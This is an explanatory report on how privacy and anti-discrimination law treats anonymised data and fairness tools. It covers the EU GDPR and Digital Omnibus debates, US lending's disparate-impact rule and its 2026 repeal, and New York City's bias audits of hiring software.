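The institute decides how to use the table and will never send it back, so the table is assessed from the institute's position. It fails under the simplified approach. Each code is unique, and only one woman has diabetes, so the records are isolated. A pharmacy file showing a diabetic woman of the same age and area might match record 91C. Anyone who knows that Emil, a man born in 1968 who lives in area 41, took part in the study can infer that he has epilepsy, because all three men do.

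Under the contextual approach, by contrast, the table is probably anonymous for the institute. Suppose 900 men born in 1968 live in area 41. A researcher whose neighbour is one of them would have only a 1 in 300 chance of being right if she guessed that he was in the table. Nobody at the institute treated the patients, and the institute has no list of participants and guards the file well. A leak is possible, but it would be unlikely to reach Emil's friends. In a very similar example, the EDPB reasons that no relevant person would know who was in the data. A careful institute would still delete the codes if it did not need them and check the diabetes record again.

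Small changes in the facts can reverse that answer.

| Change | Likely status of the table |
|---|---|
| The institute does the analysis on the hospital's instructions | Personal for the institute, because a processor takes the hospital's position |
| The institute gives the table to an insurer that knows which of its customers were in the study | Personal for the insurer, and indirectly for the institute |
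| A researcher used to work on the ward and remembers who took part | Personal for the institute |
| Hackers could steal both the table and the hospital's list | Not anonymous for the hackers, so the hospital should improve its security and test again |

The cloud company that added up the clinic's encrypted numbers is in the position described in the first row. It works on the clinic's behalf, so if the figures are personal data for the clinic, they are also personal data for the company, even though it sees only the encrypted versions. Encryption therefore doesn't exempt the company from the GDPR, though it does make a leak far less harmful.

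Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor, a file that meets the standard generally stays de-identified wherever it goes. The European test depends on who holds the file, which fits the actual risk better because an insurer and a stranger know different things about the people in it. However, this makes the outcome less certain. A small clinic can work through Safe Harbor's list of 18 identifiers, but it may struggle to find out what a recipient knows, and a regulator checking the clinic's decision has the same difficulty.

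### The Commission's attempt to redraw the line

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding the holder-by-holder test to Article 4(1) of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also contained the browser signal. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission presented the package as saving €5 billion by 2029. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. Nor would it become personal for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person.

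A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission decide, by implementing act, when pseudonymised data stop being personal for a particular organisation. Implementing acts are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law, without Parliament having to pass another one. The Commission would have had to consult the EDPB first.

Most of the new definition repeated the Court's ruling, but the part about later recipients seems to have gone further. The Court had said that when an organisation makes data available to someone able to identify the people in them, the data are personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the organisation. Under the new definition, the institute in the hospital example could more easily have argued that the law didn't apply to the table while the institute looked for an insurer to buy it.

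The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both changes in a joint opinion. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they said the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to letting the Commission decide the law's reach by implementing act. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. More than 130 civil society groups and unions called the package the largest rollback of digital rights the EU had attempted, according to Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026).

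Barczentewicz, who writes for a think tank that lobbied for the changes, argues that the regulators who enforce a law should not also decide its limits. He points out that the EDPB has read the cookie rules so broadly that ordinary browser transmissions can require consent. He thinks losing Article 41a matters more than losing the new definition, which might not have changed how regulators behave. digidata (2026) argues in *Context Is Not a Loophole* that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, companies will keep using identifiable data under heavier and more opaque arrangements.

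The second argument is better, because a tool that brings no legal benefit will attract fewer users. However, the argument supports the Court's test more than the Commission's additions to it. The complaint about the regulators also applies to the Commission, which would not have been neutral because it had presented the package as a way to cut business costs.

### The Council's version

The member states removed both provisions in their first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* concluded that they had ended the attempt to reopen the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) but still wanted the whole package rejected.

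Some governments wanted the GDPR's articles to cover pseudonymisation, and in April the Council's presidency proposed a new Article 29a. According to its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the article would move language from Recitals 26 and 28 into the binding text, including the test of means reasonably likely to be used. It would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation "may effectively prevent persons other than the controller from identifying a data subject". By May the draft gave the EDPB twelve months to issue it.

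The presidency said it put the article among the general obligations of controllers and processors because pseudonymisation is a means of complying with them. This placement reflects a difference between the two proposals. The Commission wanted rules under which pseudonymisation could qualify for an exemption, while the Council treated it mainly as a compliance method and left regulators to say when it does more than help with compliance.

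Barczentewicz calls the article worse than useless because it invites the EDPB to define its own jurisdiction in a document that courts generally will not review. He has a point about review, since the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to an earlier EDPB opinion because the opinion had no binding legal effect. A company that disagrees with the new criteria would probably have to wait for a regulator to act against it before a court would review them.

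The Council had hoped to agree its position in June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the industry association AAVIT. The Council settled its mandate on 21 October in document 14756/26. The mandate keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

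Parliament could still restore the Commission's definition, but the Council would have to accept it. In June, a joint draft report from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The Court's ruling remains the law in the meantime, so the Council's deletion did not bring back the strict reading of 2014.

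### Google's Privacy Sandbox

In 2019 Google announced Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to let advertisers manage without third-party cookies, and in January 2020 it promised to remove those cookies from its Chrome browser within two years. One of the tools, Topics, had the browser work out a few subjects, such as fitness or travel, from the user's recent browsing and show a site up to three of them. In 5 per cent of cases the browser substituted a random subject, so a site could never be certain that any one of them reflected the user's browsing. An advertiser learned much less from this than from a record of the pages someone had visited.

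Google's Topics tool did not get a lighter consent rule than cookies. The ePrivacy Directive's consent rule covers more than cookies and applies even to information that identifies nobody, and Google asked its European users for consent to Topics. British competition officials worried that removing third-party cookies from Chrome would strengthen Google against rival advertising companies. Google dropped the plan to remove them in 2024, and in October 2025 it retired Topics and most of its other Privacy Sandbox tools, citing low adoption. A lighter consent rule might have helped, but advertisers had little reason to switch while third-party cookies still worked in Chrome.

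Requests for lighter treatment have won more support for particular uses of data than for particular technologies. Barczentewicz reports that the EDPB and the EDPS recommended a consent exemption for advertising based on the page's content. He adds that Britain's data protection regulator advised the government in May 2026 to drop the consent requirement for low-risk advertising activities, such as delivering an advertisement, measuring it and limiting how often one person sees it. Tracking and profiling people across services would still require consent. Topics drew on browsing across many sites, so it would probably have needed consent even under the British plan.

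### Sensitive data for bias detection

Privacy law sometimes restricts the data that a fairness tool needs. Suppose hiring software shortlists 90 of 300 applicants from one ethnic group and 10 of 100 from another. The success rates are 30 per cent and 10 per cent, but an employer that does not know the applicants' ethnicity sees only the overall rate of 25 per cent. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It does not cover sex or age, so the employer can check for bias on those grounds more easily.

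Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created a further exception. It lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data with privacy measures such as pseudonymisation and restrict access to it. They may not share it with other organisations, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

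In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to move the permission to a new Article 4a and extend it to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems and models that are not high-risk. They kept the "strictly necessary" threshold and the safeguards. Parliament's committees approved the deal by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). Marina Kaljurand, who leads on the privacy half of the Omnibus for the civil liberties committee, had warned in January that, with such a permission, the "technological neutrality of the GDPR will no longer exist".

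Kaljurand is right that the permission favours one technology, since a company that suspects bias in its human managers' decisions gets no equivalent. With the extension, many more organisations may also hold lists of people's ethnicity or health, any of which could leak. But without such data, an organisation can miss a gap as large as the one in the example, so accepting that risk seems reasonable as long as regulators enforce the conditions. The sources give no figures on how many companies have used the permission or how much bias they have removed.

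### How far the duties and the boundary have moved

The duties in Articles 25 and 32 have not changed on paper, and they may grow. The Council's April draft would extend Article 25 to processors and ask the EDPB for guidelines on the security measures that Article 32 requires. The law's coverage has narrowed slightly for recipients of coded data who cannot identify anyone. The Court did this by interpreting the existing text, and the member states refused to go further.

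These tools have both weakened and tightened regulation, but they have narrowed the GDPR's reach only modestly, partly because whoever shares the data is still bound by it. Patients can still complain about a hospital that passes on their records. Enforcement against recipients will probably be weak, because an organisation that considers its data anonymous does not have to tell a regulator that it does, and nobody has measured how often such organisations could identify people. Patients also lose some control. If Emil asks the hospital to delete his record, it may have to delete its own copy, but the institute can keep row 05D unless its contract requires deletion, and it would not know that the row was his.

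## Fairness tools in US lending

The EU's AI Act lets companies hold data on ethnicity to look for bias. US law bars lenders from asking applicants their race on most loans, with mortgages the main exception. Yet for almost fifty years, federal rules held lenders responsible for policies that had an unintended disparate impact. Because software could find such policies and suggest better ones, regulators gradually came to expect more of lenders. The federal rule behind that expectation ended in July 2026.

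### The effects test

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and stated in a footnote added in 1977 that Congress had intended an "effects test" to apply to lenders' judgments of creditworthiness. The CFPB took over the regulation in 2011.

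The legal test came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. The requirements shut out many more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court ruled them illegal even without proof that the company meant to discriminate. A Senate committee report on the 1976 credit law cited *Griggs* as a guide for applying the law.

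*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) takes the steps of a disparate-impact case from the manual that federal bank examiners share:

1. The person or agency bringing the case shows that a particular policy falls disproportionately on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the policy is a business necessity.
3. The lender can still lose if another policy would serve the same need with a less discriminatory effect.

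The official commentary on Regulation B put these steps in one sentence. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that deleted that sentence, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate need that could not "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. The commentary's example was a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men but which a lender could probably keep if income predicted repayment.

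That sentence did not mention software. But what a lender can reasonably achieve depends on the methods available, so the duty could become stricter as methods improved, even if its wording stayed the same.

Lawyers disagree about who has to look for a less discriminatory alternative. In most cases the accuser must identify one. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a lender can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have turned up an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. They argue that the lender should search because only the lender has the data and the model.

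### An impact ratio and a search

The usual measure for the first step is the impact ratio. If a lender approves 40 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of white applicants, the ratio is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67. Equal rates would give 1. Regulation B never set a minimum ratio, although many lenders borrowed the 0.8 rule of thumb used by hiring regulators. A low ratio can help a lender decide where to look for discrimination but does not prove it, since the groups may differ in income or existing debt.

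*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a search in which the lender builds a baseline model without regard to race, finds that it has a disparate impact, and then looks for other models that predict about as well with a smaller disparity. With an older scorecard, the modeller could only add or drop variables. Machine-learning models have many more settings to change, so the lender can try many more candidates.

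Suppose an invented lender has 10,000 applicants, 5,000 from each of two groups, and enough money for 5,000 loans.

| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 250 |
| Drops years at current address | 59% | 41% | 0.69 | 252 |
| Adds history of rent payments | 55% | 45% | 0.82 | 255 |
| Puts heavy weight on closing the gap | 52% | 48% | 0.92 | 330 |

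Rent payments help because some people in group B pay reliably but have never had a credit card, so the baseline model has little data on them. The third model leads to five more defaults a year, which at $6,000 each cost the lender $30,000, against perhaps $5 million in interest. Most people would say it meets the business need as well as the baseline does. The fourth costs an extra $480,000, and the lender could reasonably refuse it. Regulation B never specified what cost between these two amounts would justify refusing a model, and this became the main dispute in practice.

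The third model also moves 250 loans from group A to group B, because the lender's money is limited. A lender that could raise more money might approve everyone the new model rates as safe, and then nobody in group A would have to lose a loan.

Some gains in such a search are due to chance. Suppose the lender tests each model on 1,000 past applicants from each group. A model whose true ratio is 0.67 will usually score between 0.61 and 0.73. If the lender trains 200 such models and picks the one with the highest score, it can expect that score to be about 0.75, provided the errors are independent. In practice, models tested on the same applicants tend to have similar errors, so the false gain is smaller, but it can still make a useless change look like an improvement. To find out whether a gain is real, the lender can check the chosen model on applicants not used in the search.

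### Toolkits and estimated race

Three free software kits made these measurements routine. IBM released AI Fairness 360 in 2018, with dozens of fairness measures and about ten methods for reducing bias. Microsoft's Fairlearn compares a model's results across groups and can train a model while limiting the gap between groups. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, is mainly an auditing tool. Users upload a model's decisions, and Aequitas reports which groups the model treats worse and on which measures.

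Methods for reducing bias can be applied before, during or after training. *Reweighing*, one of the methods in IBM's kit, is applied before training, and Fairlearn's limit on the gap is applied during it. Suppose 400 of 500 past borrowers in group A repaid, and 350 of 500 in group B. Reweighing gives group B borrowers a weight of 1.07 if they repaid and 0.83 if they defaulted, and gives group A borrowers weights of 0.94 and 1.25. Both groups then have a weighted repayment rate of 75 per cent, so a model trained on these data is less likely to treat signs of belonging to group B as signs of risk.

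The simplest fairness method to apply after training a model is to set a lower passing score for one group. US lenders can't do this by race, because judging two people differently by race is intentional discrimination. In lending, fairness tools are mostly useful for measuring gaps between groups and for choosing among models that don't use race to score applicants.

A lender that is not allowed to ask applicants their race has to estimate it. The standard method combines surname and address. Suppose that 30 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70 per cent are white, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black are 0.3 × 3 to 0.7, or 0.9 to 0.7, which gives a 56 per cent chance. The lender adds up these probabilities over thousands of applicants to estimate each group's approval rate.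 The method is least accurate for Black families in mostly white suburbs, whom it tends to count as white. Because these families are often better off than average, the measured gap in approval rates can be larger than the real one.

### How often better models exist

Computer science research shows that many models can predict an outcome equally well while making different predictions for some individuals. Because these models also affect groups differently, Black and colleagues conclude that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, though a developer who doesn't look for it is unlikely to find it.

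*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) accepts much of this but shows why it is hard to say that such an algorithm "exists". With the data already in hand, it is easy to fit a rule to past applicants that would have treated them more equally and performed just as well, but that rule may be useless for new applicants. A fair comparison needs fresh data, and even then no formula can determine how close is close enough, so the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. The paper also proves that finding the best alternative can be computationally very hard, though it finds this limit weak, so a search that isn't exhaustive may still be useful.

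In 2024, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun presented a method for simple scoring models of the kind many lenders use. It either returns a less discriminatory model that meets the lender's accuracy requirement or certifies that none exists. They tried it on consumer-finance data and found models that discriminated unnecessarily. The certificate is valuable to an honest lender, which could not otherwise show that it had searched hard enough. But it covers only one family of models and one set of variables, so a lender that buys new data, such as rent records, has to repeat the search.

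Proxies for race are a harder problem. A model that isn't given race may rely heavily on the applicant's ZIP code, which tracks race closely in segregated cities. Deleting the ZIP code may achieve little, because the model can recover much of the same information from the applicant's shops, college or previous addresses, and some of that information does predict repayment. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a case in which the law is uncertain. A lender avoids paying for credit reports by building its own model, which relies on ZIP codes and is more discriminatory than a model using the reports would be. The paper holds that the law clearly requires the less discriminatory model if the costs are comparable, but the lender may argue that saving money on reports is a legitimate business need.

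### Upstart's letter and its monitor

Upstart, an online lender, used a model that considered applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records. In September 2017 the CFPB sent Upstart the agency's first no-action letter, which said that staff did not intend to recommend action against the company under ECOA for using the model. In return, Upstart agreed to test the model for fairness and report the results. The letter was in practice a weak exemption, because it did not bind courts and private borrowers could still sue.

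In 2019 the CFPB published the first results. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower, and approvals rose for every race and sex tested. The tests showed no gap that called for further analysis. However, Upstart supplied the figures itself, and the traditional model was an easy benchmark. A model that beats it could still have a fairer version that nobody has looked for.

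In early 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested loan quotes on Upstart's website for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black college, would have paid about $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. A handful of made-up profiles can't show how a model treats applicants in general, but these showed that the college mattered a great deal.

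Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed on an independent monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, which published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. The monitor found no variable that acted as a close stand-in for race. It did find that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants, but there was no comparable gap in interest rates. It then searched for alternatives and found some that narrowed the approval gap but were less accurate. The last report ended in an impasse because Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to measure a loss of accuracy, or on how much of a loss a lender must accept before the alternative stops serving the same need, a question Regulation B had left open.

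By then the letter was no longer in effect. The CFPB had renewed it in 2020, but Upstart asked to end it in 2022 so it could change its model without waiting for the agency's review.

### What examiners came to expect

The CFPB relied on estimates of race long before it took an interest in machine learning. In 2013, it and the Justice Department accused Ally, a large car-loan company, of letting dealers charge minority borrowers higher interest, and Ally paid $98 million. Car lenders do not record race, so the agencies estimated it from surnames and addresses. The industry attacked the method as inaccurate, and in 2018 Congress repealed the CFPB's guidance on car loans. Lenders learned from the Ally case that regulators could use statistical estimates to bring cases that had previously been impossible to prove, and they came to distrust the method.

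*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) reported that regulators had not said whether or how lenders should use methods from fairness research. In an April 2023 notice cited by Black and colleagues, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group, told lenders that the CFPB now expected them to search for less discriminatory alternatives to their models.

ECOA also requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. The CFPB said in a 2022 circular that lenders could not avoid this duty because their models were too complicated to explain, and added in a 2023 circular that ticking the nearest box on a standard form was not enough. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague. To comply, lenders with complex models need software that traces a score back to its causes, and the same software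 can help show which variables produce a gap between groups. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the duty to give reasons remains because it is in the statute.

The strongest statement came from the CFPB on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. It reported that its examiners had reviewed lenders' credit-scoring models, some with more than a thousand variables, and had found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners then used open-source debiasing software to build alternative models, some of which appeared to narrow the gaps with comparable accuracy. They told the lenders to test their models, look for alternatives and document the business need for what they kept.

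This greatly changed what lenders had to do, without any amendment to Regulation B. The examiners had applied the old standard, under which a policy fails if a less harmful one would work as well, using tools that made the comparison easy. But the report included no lender names, ratios or accuracy figures, so outsiders could not judge how good the alternatives were. It was also only a summary of examinations, so a new director could drop it without any formal procedure.

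In 1996 Congress amended ECOA to encourage lenders to test themselves, by barring regulators and applicants from using the results of certain self-tests against a lender that corrects what it finds. But Regulation B limits this protection to tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers. It does not cover statistical analysis of the lender's own loan files, which is how fairness software works. A lender that searched for a less discriminatory alternative and rejected it could therefore be creating evidence against itself.

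### The executive order and the 2026 rule

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B on 13 November. The 30-day comment period ran over Thanksgiving and drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The agency published the final rule unchanged on 22 April 2026. NCLC's *Bad Process Leads to Bad Rule* argues that the CFPB allowed too little time for comments and did not read them properly. The CFPB answered that the number and depth of the comments showed the time was sufficient. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation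 B*.

The CFPB bases the rule on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action. The employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA states only that a lender may not "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and the other listed traits. The CFPB says the Federal Reserve had relied only on the committee reports, which are not law.

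Opponents pointed to another section of the Fair Housing Act, on home loans, whose wording is very close to ECOA's and also lacks any phrase about effects. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this section, too, covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the housing law's exemption for property appraisers would be pointless unless Congress had assumed such liability, and that ECOA has nothing similar. Opponents also noted that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have held that ECOA covers disparate impact, though a higher court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. It also counts two other appeals courts that have assumed this without deciding it.

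The CFPB's textual argument and the reply to it are both respectable. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. The CFPB cites *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a statute has one best meaning, but the same decision requires judges to find that meaning for themselves, so they don't have to accept the agency's reading.

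The CFPB also makes a constitutional argument that fear of liability pushes lenders to adjust their policies until the racial figures balance, which means treating individuals differently by race. The American Bankers Association wrote in a letter, quoted by PYMNTS in *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, that the change will encourage "prudent, risk-based underwriting". Some lenders also told the CFPB that examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently from one visit to the next.

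The worry about balancing applies more to some uses of the tools than to others. A lender that chose the fourth model in the table would accept 80 more defaults to bring the groups closer together, and it is fair to call that balancing. A lender that started using rent payments would learn something true about individual applicants and apply it to everyone alike. Opponents complained that the CFPB gave no example of a lender that had considered race to avoid liability.

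The rule also bars for-profit lenders from running special credit programmes that select borrowers by race, colour, national origin or sex. Congress allowed such programmes in 1976 so that lenders could reach people whom ordinary lending left out. The CFPB estimates that loans from these programmes made up about 0.8 per cent of the mortgages that the government-sponsored mortgage companies bought in 2023.

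### Whether the tools played any part

In its final rule, the CFPB mentions models and testing in several places, but it never argues that fairness software makes the effects test unnecessary or justifies dropping liability. This is therefore not a case of software substituting for regulation.

Commenters told the CFPB that disparate-impact claims were especially important for AI models, because intent is hard to prove when a decision depends on many variables. The agency replied that liability may burden AI developers and so hold back models that could expand credit, and that in any case Congress had made the choice. It did not discuss whether software for finding alternatives had reduced that burden.

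Several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own policies. It declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws. Some lenders evidently wanted to keep testing but feared that it might now count against them. They had some reason to worry, because the new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies when a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected trait. If a lender added rent payments to its criteria to raise group B's approvals, a rejected applicant from group A could argue that it had broken this rule. A court might well disagree, since rent payments predict repayment for everyone, but a cautious lawyer would notice the risk.

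The CFPB comes closest to discussing substitution in its estimate of costs and benefits. Consumer groups had argued that testing helps lenders by showing them good borrowers they are missing. The agency answered that lenders don't need liability to do this, because they will continue to evaluate their policies to find profitable opportunities and comply with other laws. Yet it also counts the time that lenders will save on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" among the rule's benefits, and says that they may curtail their review of neutral policies in rural areas. When one commenter called this inconsistent, the CFPB disagreed, saying that lenders may save money but need not change anything. Some lenders may cut testing while others continue it, but a lender saves the cost of a test only by not running it.

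### Lawsuits, housing law and the states

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts the suit as the second challenge to the rule. The plaintiffs want the court to block all three of the rule's changes, which cover disparate impact, special credit programmes and statements that discourage applicants.

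Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports the plaintiffs' figures showing that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. These figures are evidence of a gap, but they don't show how much of it the effects test would have closed. The plaintiffs also cite a study that bears more directly on the CFPB's reasoning, which estimates that financial companies would earn about $2 billion more a year if they served Black customers at the same rate as others. If lenders have been forgoing that much money, the profit motive is a weak guarantee that they will look for the borrowers their models miss.

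Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders may owe nothing for what they do in the meantime, because ECOA protects those that follow an official rule in good faith before a court strikes it down.

The rule leaves in place the Fair Housing Act's protection for home loans, but the Act doesn't cover car loans, credit cards, student loans or most small-business loans. Only state law still protects those borrowers from unintended discrimination, unless a court reads ECOA differently from the CFPB.

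Massachusetts had already used its law in July 2025, when the state's attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her office said that Earnest had not tested its automated underwriting for disparate impact, and that its model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at the applicant's college. The settlement makes regular model testing and written controls a legal requirement, but only for Earnest.

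New Jersey went further in late 2025 with general rules on disparate impact that cover lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the main trade group for home lenders, sued in September 2026 to block them. Its lawyers called the state's system the "most expansive and aggressive" in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association mainly argues that the rules push lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the court accepts this argument, similar laws elsewhere could be at risk. Two weeks after the suit, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination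 Protections*).

### Whether lenders still search

No regulator collects figures on how many lenders search for less discriminatory models, and none did before the rule. The available evidence is mostly predictions. One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue them. A credit union trade association said it would welcome the greater flexibility. The CFPB did not estimate the total savings or the harm to borrowers, saying it lacked the data.

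Lenders will probably split over whether to keep testing for disparate impact, because their incentives differ. A national mortgage lender is subject to the Fair Housing Act everywhere and has little to gain by stopping. A company that makes car loans only in states without a disparate-impact law has lost its main legal reason to test, and testing costs money and may produce awkward documents. It could keep the measurement software for its own purposes and stop searching for less discriminatory alternatives without anyone outside the company knowing.

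Fairness tools made the old rule stricter in practice. The third step of a disparate-impact case, finding a less discriminatory alternative, once required an expert and some luck, but the tools let an examiner do it with free software. This stricter expectation appeared in examinations, one or two circulars and the habits of compliance departments, while the text of the rule stayed as the Federal Reserve had left it. When the CFPB deleted the effects test, the expectation ended too, without the agency having to find fault with the tools or even discuss whether they worked.

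A more specific regulation might have lasted longer. If the CFPB had written a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives into Regulation B, with a limit on how much accuracy a lender must give up, it would at least have had to explain why it was repealing that duty. The rule would also have settled the question on which Upstart and its monitor disagreed. But a president determined to end disparate-impact liability could have had that rule repealed too, because the statute does not mention effects or alternatives.

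## Bias measurement in hiring software and housing advertisements

Lenders compared approval rates between groups because an examiner or a court might ask about the gap, but Regulation B never set a numerical limit on it. In the early 2020s, two rules made similar comparisons a legal requirement. New York City requires employers that screen applicants with software to publish the figures every year, whatever they are. A settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to keep its figures for housing advertisements within set limits until June 2026.

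### What New York counts as a hiring tool

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. The law, summarised in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a new violation, so an employer that skipped the audit for a year could in theory owe more than $500,000.

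The statute's definition of these tools, quoted in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), is broad. It covers any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analysis whose score, classification or recommendation "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection took until April 2023 to finish the detailed rules, and it postponed enforcement from January to July of that year. The rules narrowed the definition of a covered tool by specifying what "substantially" means. A tool now counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's opinion.

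If a hotel chain uses software to score 1,000 applicants and rejects everyone who scores below 60, it needs an audit. It doesn't need one if a recruiter reads each score beside the CV and gives the two equal weight. In practice, the recruiter will probably start with the highest scores and stop when she has enough people to interview, so the scores determine whose CVs she reads. The chain could still honestly describe the score as one factor among several. Nobody checks that description in advance, because employers have complete discretion to decide whether the law covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

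### What the audit calculates

The auditor calculates the impact ratio, the measure that lenders use, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor bases the ratio on the share of each group that scored above the median.

Measuring bias at the median score can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and 116 men and 84 women score above the median. The rates are 58 and 42 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.72. But the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants, of whom 30 are men and 10 are women. The ratio for interviews is 0.33, and the audit doesn't have to report it.

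The rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two firms each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the tool selects 40 men and 20 women at one firm and 20 men and 40 women at the other. Each firm has a ratio of 0.5, but the combined ratio is 1.0 because the tool selected 60 men and 60 women overall.

Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and they need not test for bias by age or disability. They also decide how to get access to the tool and how to interpret what they find. The audit firm Eticas has built software that automates the calculations for employers. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, its staff Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) call the tests a minimum and list the groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's weak points.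 Eticas would presumably gain from a more demanding audit, but the exemptions for small groups, age and disability suggest that the criticism is fair.

### A ratio without a threshold

Local Law 144 does not require hiring software to meet a minimum impact ratio. Suppose a department store's software passes 30 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women to the next stage. The impact ratio is 0.4, half the usual rule of thumb of 0.8. If the store pays an auditor, posts the figure and notifies candidates, it complies with the law and can go on using the software. A bakery whose software has a ratio of 0.98 would break the law by failing to post its audit.

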